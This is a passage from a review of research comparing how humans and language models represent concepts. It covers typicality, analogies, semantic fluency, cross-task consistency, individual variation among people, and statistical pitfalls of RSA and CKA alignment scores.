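The models did worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how similar the representation of an item, such as "robin", was to the representation of its category name, "bird", and correlated this similarity with people's typicality ratings. With the fixed representations, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. Correlations were even lower in the layers that best separated the categories.

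However, Zheng and colleagues found with their SPoSE embedding that similarity does not reliably predict typicality in human data either. The models' low scores may therefore be partly due to the method.

Shani and colleagues also compared how efficiently people and models compress items into categories. Their measure adds two costs:

L = complexity + β × distortion

complexity = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n꜀ log₂ n꜀

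distortion = (1/N) Σ (distance from each item to the centre of its category)²

Here N is the number of items, n꜀ is the number in category c, and β, which sets the weight of distortion, is 1. Complexity is how many bits of information an item's category gives about which item it is. It is zero if everything belongs to one category and highest if every item has its own. Distortion is low when the members of each category lie close together. Lower totals mean more efficient compression.

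In an invented example, a model places five animals along a line: robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 7, trout at 8 and salmon at 9. People group the penguin with the other birds, but k-means clustering groups it with the fish.

| | People's categories | Clusters from k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Robin, sparrow, penguin; trout, salmon | Robin, sparrow; penguin, trout, salmon |
| Complexity | 0.97 | 0.97 |
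| Distortion | 5.83 | 0.50 |
| Total | 6.80 | 1.47 |

In the real data, the models' clusters always had lower totals than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress heavily, whereas people keep less efficient categories that preserve more meaning.

The measure gives little support for that conclusion. The human data consist of category memberships and typicality ratings, so the distances have to come from a model, and k-means forms its clusters by minimising those distances. Human categories would therefore almost certainly score worse, whatever the model was like. If researchers applied k-means to an embedding of human judgements, its clusters would probably score better than people's own categories too. The totals also depend on the scale of the representations. Dividing every position in the example by ten would make the totals nearly equal, at 1.03 and 0.98.

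### Moving from one concept to another

In a semantic fluency task, people name as many members of a category as they can. In *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026) compared the animals that 82 people each listed in three minutes with lists from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. To vary the models' lists, they asked each model to play people in 30 occupations and used eight temperature settings. They also made the models' lists span the same range of lengths as the human lists.

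The researchers used a separate model to turn the animals into embeddings, then calculated three measures from them. Step size is how much the embedding of the list so far changes when the next animal is added. Spread is the average distance of the animals' embeddings from their centre. Entropy measures how unpredictable the sequence of large and small steps is. The table shows the estimated difference between each model and people.

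| Measure | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | −0.085 | −0.068 | −0.106 |
| Spread | −0.058 | −0.016 | −0.025 |
| Entropy | −0.192 | −0.187 | −0.211 |

People took larger steps, ranged more widely and were less predictable than every model. Changing the temperature could make a model match people on one measure, but no setting matched them on all three. The predictability result, measured by entropy, is the hardest to interpret, because the researchers counted a step as large if it exceeded the median for its list, which makes about half the steps in any list large. The task also measures retrieval, so a person who runs out of pets and jumps to sea creatures may organise animals in the same way as a model that keeps naming pets.

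Analogies test whether a system can apply the relation between one pair of concepts to another pair. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), six models completed 846 analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to …". People had already given 26,265 answers to these problems, about 31 per problem. The researchers represented the answers with GloVe, a set of fixed word embeddings like FastText's. For each problem, they averaged the human and model embeddings separately and calculated the cosine similarity between the two averages.

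Two random halves of the human sample matched each other at 0.898. The best model, GPT-5-mini, matched people at 0.825, and the lowest, Gemma 3, at 0.781. The true gap between models and people is probably slightly larger, because the models' answers were compared with the full human sample, whose average is less noisy than that of a half.

Models agreed closely with people on opposites, such as "happy is to sad as black is to white", but poorly on some other relations. People tended to complete "diary is to person as biography is to …" with "author", while models tended to choose "subject". Both answers are reasonable, because the person is both the diary's author and its subject.

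The models' answers were less human-like but no worse. A further 390 people rated 4,048 completed analogies from 1 to 7. On average, answers from five of the six models scored 0.08 to 0.18 points higher than human answers, and the sixth model's scored about the same. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to …", the models' answer, "shock", scored 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62. The models scored higher mainly because people gave many weak answers. The difference disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers.

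The models' answers also fit a classic theory of analogy more closely than people's did. In this theory, the answer to "A is to B as C is to …" lies at B − A + C in a space of concepts, completing a parallelogram. Earlier work had found that people often give a word similar to C instead. But people rated answers more highly when they fitted the parallelogram better, so the theory seems to describe people's preferences better than the analogies they produce.

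### Does training on images remove the sensory gap?

Training on images may narrow the gap but has not closed it. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM, treating the first model in each pair as trained on images and the second as trained only on text. The improvement was greatest for the properties most closely related to vision, such as imageability and touch. How closely a property was related to vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement between the GPT models and 26% between the Google models.

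These figures do not establish that training on images caused the difference, because the models in each pair also differed in many other ways. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the earlier GPT models was no greater for colour (0.15) than for pitch (0.16) or taste (0.16), and they suggest that it came from richer training on text. However, they presented colours as hex codes, and photographs may not teach a model much about those. DeepSeek-V3's performance is harder to reconcile with the image explanation, because the model learned from text alone but performed comparably to GPT-4 in an additional test by Xu and colleagues.

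Newer models trained on images still differ from people. The two Gemma 3 models that Chlapanis and colleagues examined accept images, but their sensory ratings remained far below the human ceiling. These models are small, at 4 and 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Photographs also contain no smells and convey little about how a movement feels.

*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites evidence that training a model on some of the human sensory and motor ratings also substantially improves its ratings of other words. If a few thousand ratings are enough for this, some of the gap between models and humans may come from how models use what they have learned from text.

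Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see language models as a way to separate the contributions of language and the senses, which are hard to separate in people. For vision, researchers would need pairs of models that have the same design and training text and differ only in whether one also learned from images.

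## Do different tasks and different people give the same answer?

If a measurement captures how someone organises concepts, it should give much the same result when researchers change the task. For people and everyday objects, it mostly does. In 2023 tests, GPT-3's similarity structure differed greatly between tasks. Newer models have been steadier in some tests, but the structure measured from their answers still differs from the one measured from their activations. People also differ, so a model's score depends partly on whose judgements researchers compare it with.

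### Three tasks and two countries

In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) measured the structure of the same 30 concepts in three ways. Half were tools, and half were reptiles and amphibians.

- **Feature lists:** in an earlier Belgian study, 1,003 Dutch speakers had listed features of various objects, and four raters had then judged which features applied to which objects.
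- **Triplets:** 18 American online workers each answered 200 anchored questions, such as whether a chisel or a toad is more similar in meaning to a paint brush.
- **Pairwise ratings:** ten American online workers each rated all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

The researchers calculated distances between the objects from each set of judgements and compared these distances using the squared Procrustes correlation, which is 1 when two structures match perfectly. The correlation was 0.96 between the human feature lists and the triplets, 0.84 between the feature lists and the pairwise ratings, and 0.72 between the triplets and the ratings.

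The figure of 0.96 is the best evidence about culture, because it comes from comparing Dutch speakers in Belgium with English speakers in the United States. Only the feature lists were in Dutch, so the study cannot separate the effect of culture from that of the task, but with such a close match, neither effect is likely to be large. The lowest figure, 0.72, comes from comparing two tasks that American workers did in English. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites the study as showing that people's conceptual structures are consistent across cultures, though the study shows this only for two Western populations and 30 familiar objects.

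GPT-3 did the same three tasks. It listed 580 features for the 30 objects, then answered a yes-or-no question about every combination of object and feature. Its lists included only 786 of the 17,400 combinations, but it answered yes for 7,845. The table shows how well the structure from each task matched the human structures.

| GPT-3's task | Human feature lists | Human triplets | Human pairwise ratings |
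|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists, after the yes-or-no questions | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Triplets | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Pairwise ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

GPT-3's feature lists and triplets matched each other at 0.72, the same as the lowest human figure. Its pairwise ratings matched the other two tasks no higher than 0.5, so most of the inconsistency came from the pairwise ratings.

Two smaller models from Google, Flan-T5 XXL and Flan-UL2, did only the triplets and the ratings. Asked which was more similar to a shovel, both chose an alligator over a spanner, and Flan-T5 XXL's ratings did not separate tools from reptiles.

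Suresh and colleagues suggest that people use a stable conceptual core in every task. A language model computes its representation of a word from the surrounding text, so it may have no such core. But these early models may have just been bad at using a rating scale, since GPT-3 had enough information about the objects to do well on the other two tasks. Averaging ten people's ratings also reduces noise and gives finer distinctions than whole numbers from 1 to 7. When models reasoned before answering, their structures came closer to people's, but consistency across tasks improved for only some models, and none reached the human level.

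### Are newer models more consistent?

Later studies have tested other kinds of consistency, with mixed results. In their reverse dictionary study, Xu and colleagues varied the number of example definitions in the prompt. The similarity structure of Llama 3's activations after one example correlated at 0.80 with the structure after 120 examples, and this correlation rose to 0.97 after 24 examples. The structure therefore changed little after 24 examples, but the task was the same throughout.

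The latest version of *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares two response formats, rating and ranking. It covers eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 72 people in the United States. They imagined everyday situations that made them feel one of 15 emotions, and rated each situation on 17 dimensions, such as how pleasant it was or how much effort it took. They also ranked the dimensions by how well each one distinguished a given pair of emotions.

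If someone ranks effort as the main difference between two emotions, their ratings of those emotions should differ most on effort. The models' rankings and ratings agreed moderately well, with correlations of up to 0.55 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. For people, the correlation was 0.06, not significantly different from zero.

The models were therefore more consistent than people in this test, the reverse of the 2023 result. This may be because people don't know which dimensions drive their own ratings. The models may also answer both questions from standard descriptions of emotions in their training text, which would make the answers agree. Either way, the GPT-3 results don't support a general rule that models are less coherent than people.

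### Answers and activations

Researchers can also check whether a model's answers and its activations give the same structure. Du and colleagues did this for 48 THINGS objects with two models whose activations are public. They calculated one similarity matrix from each model's odd-one-out answers and another from the cosine distances between its activations.

| Correlation between | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 |
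|---|---|---|
| The model's answers and people's | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| The model's activation distances and people's answers | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| The model's answers and its activation distances | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Llama 3.1's answers and activations matched people about equally well, but their structures differed. Its answers alone account for 26% of the variation in the human similarities. A weighted combination of answers and activations would account for 32%, so the activations contain some human-like structure that the answers lack. For Qwen2-VL, adding the activations would raise the figure only from 49% to 52%.

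*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern in small language models. The researchers used questions such as whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to the anchor word "cat". At least 17 people had answered each question, and the researchers kept the 2,539 questions with a majority answer. They tested 32 models from six families, using each model's activations to determine which word was closer to the anchor.

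The table shows how often some of the models matched the majority. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Activations before instruction tuning | Activations after tuning | Answers after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 66% | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 78% | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 81% | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 77% | 79% | 70% |
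| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 77% | 82% | 83% |

The average person matched the majority 82% of the time. As with the Levels dataset, a model could score higher than this. The activation scores are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer did best on these same questions.

The smallest models had fairly human-like activations but answered no better than chance, while the largest did equally well on both measures. The gap was widest for the OpenELM models, which almost never gave a valid answer even though their activations matched the majority 77% to 82% of the time.

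On some questions, people and activations consistently disagreed. Most people chose "meow" as closer to "cat", but "rat" was closer in the activations of every untuned model. People also matched "dryer" with "lint", while the models matched it with "dishwasher". Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes match words by association and models more often by type, but caution that this is based on only a few examples.

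The study also compares the activations of the same models before and after instruction tuning, which the work on instruction tuning did not do. All four sizes of Qwen2.5 improved by 11 to 14 percentage points after tuning, while the Llama models improved by only one or two. Tuning may therefore change some models' representations as well as their answers. However, the researchers gave the untuned models each word on its own and the tuned models the same word in a chat format, so some of the improvement may come from the extra context.

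By reasoning, a model can also reach a human-like answer that the distances between its representations of single words do not predict. For two models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, activations matched the majority answer only 64% and 71% of the time, but the larger model gave that answer 80% of the time after reasoning.

### How much do answers reveal about activations?

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, asked how much of a model's internal structure researchers could recover from its answers alone. They gave eight tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters two tasks that used the same 5,000 nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model was given one noun and chose the two most related words from a list of 16. For each given noun, 313 lists covered every other noun once. In the free-association task, the model produced five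 words in response to a noun, and did this 126 times for each noun.

The researchers treated two nouns as similar if they led to similar patterns of answers. Averaged over all models and layers, these similarities correlated with similarities computed from the models' activations at 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. In free association, an answer can be any word, so two related nouns may have few answers in common, which makes their similarity hard to estimate. The lower correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model organises the nouns differently in the two tasks.

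The average similarities in the other seven models' activations were a much better predictor, correlating at 0.74 with those of the model in question. Much of a model's internal structure is therefore shared by many models, and its own answers add only a little information about the part that isn't shared.

The activations themselves changed with the context. Their correlation with the forced-choice answers was 0.35 when the researchers averaged a noun's activations over 50 ordinary sentences, and 0.46 when they placed the noun in the task instructions. The layer that best matched the answers also moved, from about 72% of the way through the network to about 30%. The structure a study finds in activation distances therefore depends on the context the researchers chose.

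### Which reading is the model's concept?

Both measures can mislead. Activation distances may include differences that the model never uses, and OpenELM's invalid answers are weak evidence of how it represents cats.

If a system relies on its concepts to categorise, infer and remember, the better reading of those concepts is the one that predicts what the model does in other tasks. Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that readings from activations do this. They compared Llama 3 with 66 other models, and those with a structure more similar to Llama 3's tended to score higher on a range of language and reasoning tests (a correlation of 0.83). But larger, better-trained models tend to do better at most things, so the structure may not cause the higher scores. Schiekiera and colleagues make a similar point about their own correlations, and recommend altering the activations to see whether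 the answers change.

A model's answers are better suited than its activations to comparisons with people, as long as the model can do the task and has room to reason, because the human judgements are answers too. Activations are more useful for finding out what information a model has, especially a small model that answers badly. When the two measures disagree as much as they did for Qwen2-VL, neither 0.70 nor 0.42 alone fairly summarises how human-like the model's concepts are.

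### Wording, order and instructions

A small change of wording can ruin a measurement of a model's answers. Linhardt and colleagues first gave the models the same question that people had seen, with no further instructions. Most models scored close to zero, which the researchers attribute to answers in a form their scoring did not accept. Asking for exactly one word fixed this for most models, although Phi-3.5-mini also needed to be told not to repeat the anchor or write a full sentence. Giving a model and a person identical instructions is therefore not always the fairest way to compare them.

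The order of the options had a large effect only on the smaller Qwen models, but it could still have distorted the results. The majority answer came first in 70% of the original questions, so a model that always chose the first word would have scored 70%. The researchers randomised the order to avoid this.

People's judgements also change with the instructions. Thinking about pets makes a snake and a raccoon seem more alike, and in Tversky's experiments, people's similarity ratings for two countries even depended on which was named first. A model with no such order effect would be more consistent than people but less like them. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) repeated the order test with eight models, and only GPT-4 and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters showed significant effects in the same direction as people.

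A good measurement should therefore stay the same when only the answer format or the order of two words in a list changes, but it should change when the question is about something else. Some researchers have deliberately built models that adjust their similarities to the context. To find out whether a model's answers change as people's do, researchers have to give both the same new instructions.

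*Too Categorical to be Human* asked all its human participants to rate situations as if they were experiencing them, but also gave the models other instructions. Asking about another person's experience made the models separate the emotions even more sharply. Telling them to answer as someone of a particular nationality barely changed the structure. Giving them a personality reduced the separation, but the personalities with the largest effect also made the ratings themselves less like people's. Without human answers to the same instructions, it is hard to tell which of these changes were human-like.

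### Whose concepts are the standard?

Many of the human judgements in this field, including those in THINGS, come from online workers in the United States. Even within that group, people disagree about common animals. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) collected judgements from 1,799 people about ten animals or ten American politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about one target, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Every question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so few of them were guessing.

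Marti and colleagues put agreement between people at 50% on average, and between 33% and 62% for individual concepts. They take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. However, these figures cannot be simple rates of matching answers. If 70% of people choose one of two answers, two random people will match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The match rate is lowest when opinion is evenly split, and even then it is about 50% in a large group, so a rate of 33% is impossible.

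The study's main analysis is better evidence. It sorts people into groups that answer alike, without fixing the number of groups in advance. Once the program has placed n people, the next person starts with a probability of x/(n + 1) of joining a group with x members, and 1/(n + 1) of starting a new one. This favours a few large groups. The program then combines these probabilities with how well each grouping explains people's answers, allowing for how inconsistently people answered repeated questions.

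With about 100 people per concept, the analysis found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The probability that two random people belonged to the same group ranged from about 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features. For example, most agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Their answers gave 6 to 11 groups for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians, so the variation is not limited to one task.

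The exact number of groups is less certain than the existence of stable differences, because a program that sorts people into groups will do so even if they vary only by degree. People in different groups may also use "finch" for exactly the same birds but differ in which features of a finch matter most to them.

Most people did not realise how much others differed. On average, they expected about two-thirds of people to agree with them, whether the true figure was close to zero or close to 80%. Researchers who rely on their own sense of what people think could easily make the same mistake.

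### An average that matches no one

Most comparisons with models use pooled or averaged human judgements. Marti and colleagues note an old warning from psychometrics that the "average person" may not resemble any actual participant. In an invented example, Ana judges animals by where they live, and Ben by what kind of animal they are. They rate three pairs from 1 to 7.

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Average |
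|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin and salmon | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Penguin and robin | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Robin and salmon | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ana would pick the robin as the odd one out, and Ben would pick the salmon. The average makes the penguin equally similar to the robin and the salmon, which neither of them believes. A model that copied the average would have a correlation of 1 with the pooled data, while a model that copied Ana would have a correlation of only 0.65, even though it would match a real person perfectly.

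In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people each arranged the same 100 photographs by similarity, using the multi-arrangement method. The researchers compared the results with DreamSim, a vision model trained on the pooled similarity judgements of many people. The average correlation between DreamSim's similarities and a single participant's was only 0.245.

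Chong and colleagues then personalised DreamSim by giving each of its 1,792 features a separate weight for each participant. They fitted the weights to 80 of the photographs and tested them on the other 20, over repeated splits. The correlation rose for all eight participants, to an average of 0.314. Some of this gain could come from adapting the model to the task rather than to the person. But the personalised models also largely reproduced which participants judged alike (a correlation of 0.77), and a general adaptation to the task would not do that.

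Two participants whose brain scans showed similar responses to the photographs were no more likely than other pairs to judge the photographs alike.

The choice of person can also affect comparisons between models. Hong and colleagues compared each of their five language models with each of 20 Mandarin speakers. Larger models were closer to people, but size explained only 16% of the variation across these 100 comparisons. The rest includes differences between the people and differences between the models other than size.

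### Do models vary as people do?

A model could reproduce the range of human answers instead of matching an average or an individual. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested this with ten open models of 7 billion parameters each. It simulated groups of people by raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, or by asking the model to play people of different ages, occupations and backgrounds.

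Murthy and colleagues gave simulated people Marti's questions about animals and politicians, and also asked them to name the colour that goes best with each of 199 words, such as "chalk". In the colour task, each simulated person answered twice. Among real people, two answers from the same person tend to be closer than answers from different people, because individuals have their own stable associations. If answers from different simulated people are as close as two answers from the same one, the group behaves like one person answering many times.

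None of the models reached human levels of diversity in these tests. Developers often train models further on preferences between answers to make them helpful and safe, and models with this training were generally less diverse than similar models without it. Making a model's answers more random is therefore a poor substitute for recruiting people who differ from each other.

These models are now old and small, but *Too Categorical to be Human* found a similar lack of variety in newer ones. For each of the 15 emotions, the eight models agreed with one another more closely than eight random groups of people did. Models from the same company did not agree noticeably more with each other than with the rest, and the researchers suspect that all the models are alike because their training data is similar.

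Models' activations are also a poor guide to which questions divide people. Linhardt and colleagues measured how clearly each model's activations favoured one word over the other, and compared this with how strongly people agreed with each other. The correlation was below 0.4 even for models that matched the majority as often as the average person did, and larger models did no better.

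## How much does a score depend on the items and the scale?

An alignment score depends partly on which items researchers compare and how they group them. Chance can also account for some of the score.

### Broad categories can carry a score

In the four-item example of a dog, a cat, a car and a bus, the RSA correlation was 0.83. The person and the model both ranked dog-cat and car-bus as the two most similar pairs. If we count only the four pairs that join an animal to a vehicle, the correlation falls to 0.60. The model's errors on those pairs are the same, but the correlation no longer reflects its success in separating animals from vehicles.

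That credit could hide much larger errors. If the model ranked the four animal–vehicle pairs in the opposite order from the person, the correlation for those pairs would be −1, but the correlation for all six pairs would still be 0.37.

### Different features, same score

A model can also separate the broad categories for the wrong reason. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that two systems can get a high RSA score while relying on different features of the pictures. This happens when items that are alike in one feature are also alike in the other. For example, glossy balloons and light bulbs have similar surfaces and shapes, while a dog differs from a light bulb in both. On such items, a system that compares only surfaces and one that compares only shapes would produce nearly the same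 distances.

The simplest demonstration uses objects described by two numbers. One system measures similarity by the distance between two points, and the other by the angle between them from the origin. Birds cluster around (1, 8) and bicycles around (8, 1). These points are 9.9 units and 76 degrees apart, so both systems separate the two groups, and the systems' similarity scores are highly correlated. Dogs cluster around (1, 1) and airplanes around (8, 8), which are also 9.9 units apart but lie in the same direction from the origin. Only the first system clearly separates these groups, and the correlation is low.

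Dujmović and colleagues then tested real image classifiers. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. They trained others on copies of the photographs with a single pixel altered, and each category had its own position for that pixel. These networks came to rely entirely on the pixel, classifying the pictures perfectly when it was there and performing near chance when it wasn't.

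In one version, the researchers chose the positions so that the distances between them closely matched the ordinary network's distances between categories (a correlation above 0.90). On pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between the pixel-reading network and the ordinary one was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. Scores were much lower when the positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances. On pictures without the pixel, scores were low for all the pixel-reading networks.

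The same method worked with brain recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 pictures in eight categories. This time the researchers added a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, placed so that the distances between its positions matched the distances between categories in the monkeys' brain activity. A network that used only the patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on the ordinary pictures.

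Dujmović and colleagues also tested pixels that followed only a broad hierarchy, because real pictures may be unlikely to contain a cue that copies a brain's similarity structure so closely. Pixels for animals and people were closer to each other than to those for inanimate objects, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. Averaged over five such arrangements, the pixel-reading networks matched human brain activity for 92 pictures as well as an ordinarily trained network did. They scored significantly lower when the pixels were in random positions. A texture or colour that roughly follows the same hierarchy could therefore have the same effect.

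These experiments show that shared categories can produce a misleading score, but Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether this explains any published result. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* argues that such confounds probably exist in the datasets researchers use. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) studied which visual features let networks predict the macaque recordings and concluded that accurate prediction is not a good measure of alignment.

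### Replies from defenders of RSA

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, one of RSA's developers, and Diedrichsen have argued that ignoring some differences is an advantage. As Dujmović and colleagues describe this argument, later stages of the brain can use the information in a similarity structure without depending on which neurons carry it. Dujmović and colleagues agree that RSA can reasonably ignore which neurons are active, but they object that it also ignores which features of the picture produced the activity.

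A more radical reply is that the similarity structure is the representation, so two systems with the same structure represent the items in the same way by definition. On this view, the pixel-reading networks count as similar to ordinary ones. But the similarity disappears when the pixels are removed from the pictures, so even someone who accepts this view has to specify which pictures the similarity holds for.

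The most practical answer is to choose better items. In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) designed sets of faces for which models predict different similarities. They trained six networks with the same architecture on different tasks or pictures. Each network in turn stood in for the human participant, while a program adjusted computer-generated faces to make that network's similarities as hard as possible for the other five to predict.

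Ninety people then arranged pairs of faces along a line from "identical" to "maximally different", with 30 people for each of three sets of faces. On randomly chosen faces, no network was significantly better than all the others. The same was true on faces chosen to cover a wide range of differences, where all six networks came close to the noise ceiling. On the purpose-built faces, a network trained to recover the settings that had generated each face matched people's judgments significantly better than the other five, and a second purpose-built set gave the same result. That network had an advantage because it had learned from the same face generator that produced the test faces. But the study shows that a score near the noise ceiling does not identify the right model if other models score just as high.

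Researchers can test their analysis in advance by simulating answers from a known model and checking whether the analysis identifies that model. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports that its analysis identified the right model less than 80% of the time, even with millions of triplets.

Even with better items, a low score can also be misleading. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives the example of four units that encode a direction on a circle. Each unit responds most to its own preferred direction and not at all to directions 90 degrees or more away. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart.

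If the units' preferred directions are north, east, south and west, then north and east each activate a single, different unit, so their dot product is 0. If all the preferred directions turn by 45 degrees, north and east each activate two units and share one of them, so their dot product is 0.5. A simple readout can recover any direction perfectly from either set of units. The similarities differ even though the two codes are equally useful, at least for tasks in which no direction is special.

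### A test with a known answer

Changing the items nearly always changes a score. To tell whether the new score is better or worse, researchers need to know the right answer beforehand, so Khaous and Wisniewski used vowels. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which depend on how high and how far back the tongue is, give each vowel a position on a map. Researchers can calculate these positions from a recording without using the models they want to test.

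Khaous and Wisniewski asked how much more closely trained speech and audio models match this map than simple frequency measurements, which involve no learning. To judge whether a difference was large, they placed their 27 representations on a scale with known points. The table gives median RSA scores over the 15 languages.

| What they compared with the vowel map | Score |
|---|---|
| The map itself | 0.99997 |
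| Trained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| Frequency measurements | 0.85 |
| Models trained to compress audio | 0.84 |
| Untrained networks | 0.50 |
| A model trained on images | 0.33 |

The simple frequency measurements score almost as high, so 0.90 is less impressive than it looks on its own. Khaous and Wisniewski therefore expressed each effect as a share of the distance from the untrained networks' score to a perfect match. The trained models' lead over the frequency measurements is 9.4% of that distance.

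Anchoring the scale this way also makes different measures easier to compare. The raw lead was 0.047 with RSA, 0.029 with CKA and 0.012 with Procrustes alignment. As a share of each measure's range, it was 9.4%, 8.7% and 6.7%.

To test the effect of the items, the researchers drew random sets from 28 English vowel categories, 500 at each of six sizes. With sets of five vowels, the measured lead of one kind of system over another differed by 0.146 on average between two sets, while the lead they were trying to measure was only 0.0545. Two research teams using different sets could therefore easily disagree about which kind of system is better. Because random sets may be unrealistic, the researchers also limited the test to sets about as spread out as the vowels of real languages, but this reduced the effect by only a fifth.

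The average lead barely changed with the number of vowels, differing by only 0.005 between sets of five and the full 28. But a single small set was less reliable. Rankings of the 16 trained models and frequency measurements from two random sets of five vowels correlated at 0.31, compared with 0.84 for sets of 14 and 0.92 for sets of 20. Some of this improvement is automatic, because any two sets of 20 must share at least 12 of the 28 vowels.

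Grouping the vowels more coarsely raised the scores of weak representations more than those of strong ones. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 categories into 12, the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest only 0.03. One strong model's lead over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.32 to 0.22. Broad categories can therefore make a weak model look better than it is, as they did in the four-item example.

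Even a routine step such as discarding very short vowels can change a score. In Polish, the only language in which the frequency measurements did better than the trained models, raising the minimum vowel length from 0 to 100 milliseconds reduced the frequency measurements' lead from 0.047 to 0.002. The ranking of languages by the size of the trained models' lead was especially sensitive to these choices. Changing the minimum length or the type of distance produced rankings that correlated at only about 0.5 with the original.

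The exact figures apply to vowels, and the results for random sets come only from English. Human concepts have no equivalent of the vowel map, because their similarity structure is what researchers are trying to discover. Researchers can still repeat an analysis with different subsets of their items, and *Statistical inference on representational geometries* provides software for testing whether conclusions generalise. But repeating the analysis will not reveal a confound present throughout the collection.

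### Chance agreement and how to correct it

Two systems with nothing in common can get a high score if there are few items and many activations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed this with random numbers in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

Suppose two networks each produce 1,000 random activations for every item. An item's dot product with itself will be about 1,000, while its dot product with another item will usually be within a few dozen of zero. Both networks' tables therefore have large values along the diagonal, where each item meets itself, and small ones elsewhere. CKA counts this as agreement. For n items and two random systems with p and q dimensions that all vary equally, the score is roughly

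CKA by chance ≈ √( p/(n + p) × q/(n + q) )

A human embedding with 50 dimensions and a model layer with 4,000 activations would score about 0.57 by chance on 100 items, 0.13 on the 1,854 THINGS objects and 0.04 on 10,000 items. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so the chance score is usually lower. It still tends to rise with layer width, which can make a larger model look more human-like.

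RSA avoids this bias because it leaves out the diagonal. The correlations average exactly zero across all possible shuffles of one system's items. With few items, a single correlation can still be high by chance, as the four-item example showed.

There are two main corrections. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a debiased version of CKA, which removes the contribution of the diagonal. Gröger and colleagues offer a more general method that works with any measure. They keep one system fixed, shuffle the items of the other so that "dog" might line up with "bus", and recalculate the score. After 200 shuffles, they find a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and calculate

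calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

If the raw score is below the threshold, the calibrated score is zero. A raw score of 0.70 becomes 0.25 if the threshold is 0.60, and 0.67 if the threshold is 0.10.

Choosing the best layer also inflates scores. If one model has 12 layers and another has 24, there are 288 pairs of layers to compare, and the highest of 288 scores will be above average even for random data. Correcting each pair separately does not fix this, so Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer, record the highest score from each shuffle, and use those scores to set the threshold. In the vowel study, letting each model use its best layer accounted for 46% of the reported lead over systems with only one layer.

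Shuffling all the items tests whether two systems have anything in common, but a model that only separates animals from vehicles would pass. A stricter test shuffles items only within their categories. In the four-item example, this means swapping the dog with the cat, the car with the bus, both pairs, or neither. The four resulting correlations average 0.66, so most of the original 0.83 comes from the two broad categories.

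### The Platonic representation hypothesis

These corrections have changed the evidence for a prominent claim about AI models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. They suggested that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of their evidence was that more capable language models were more similar to vision models, both on CKA and on measures of which items lie close together.

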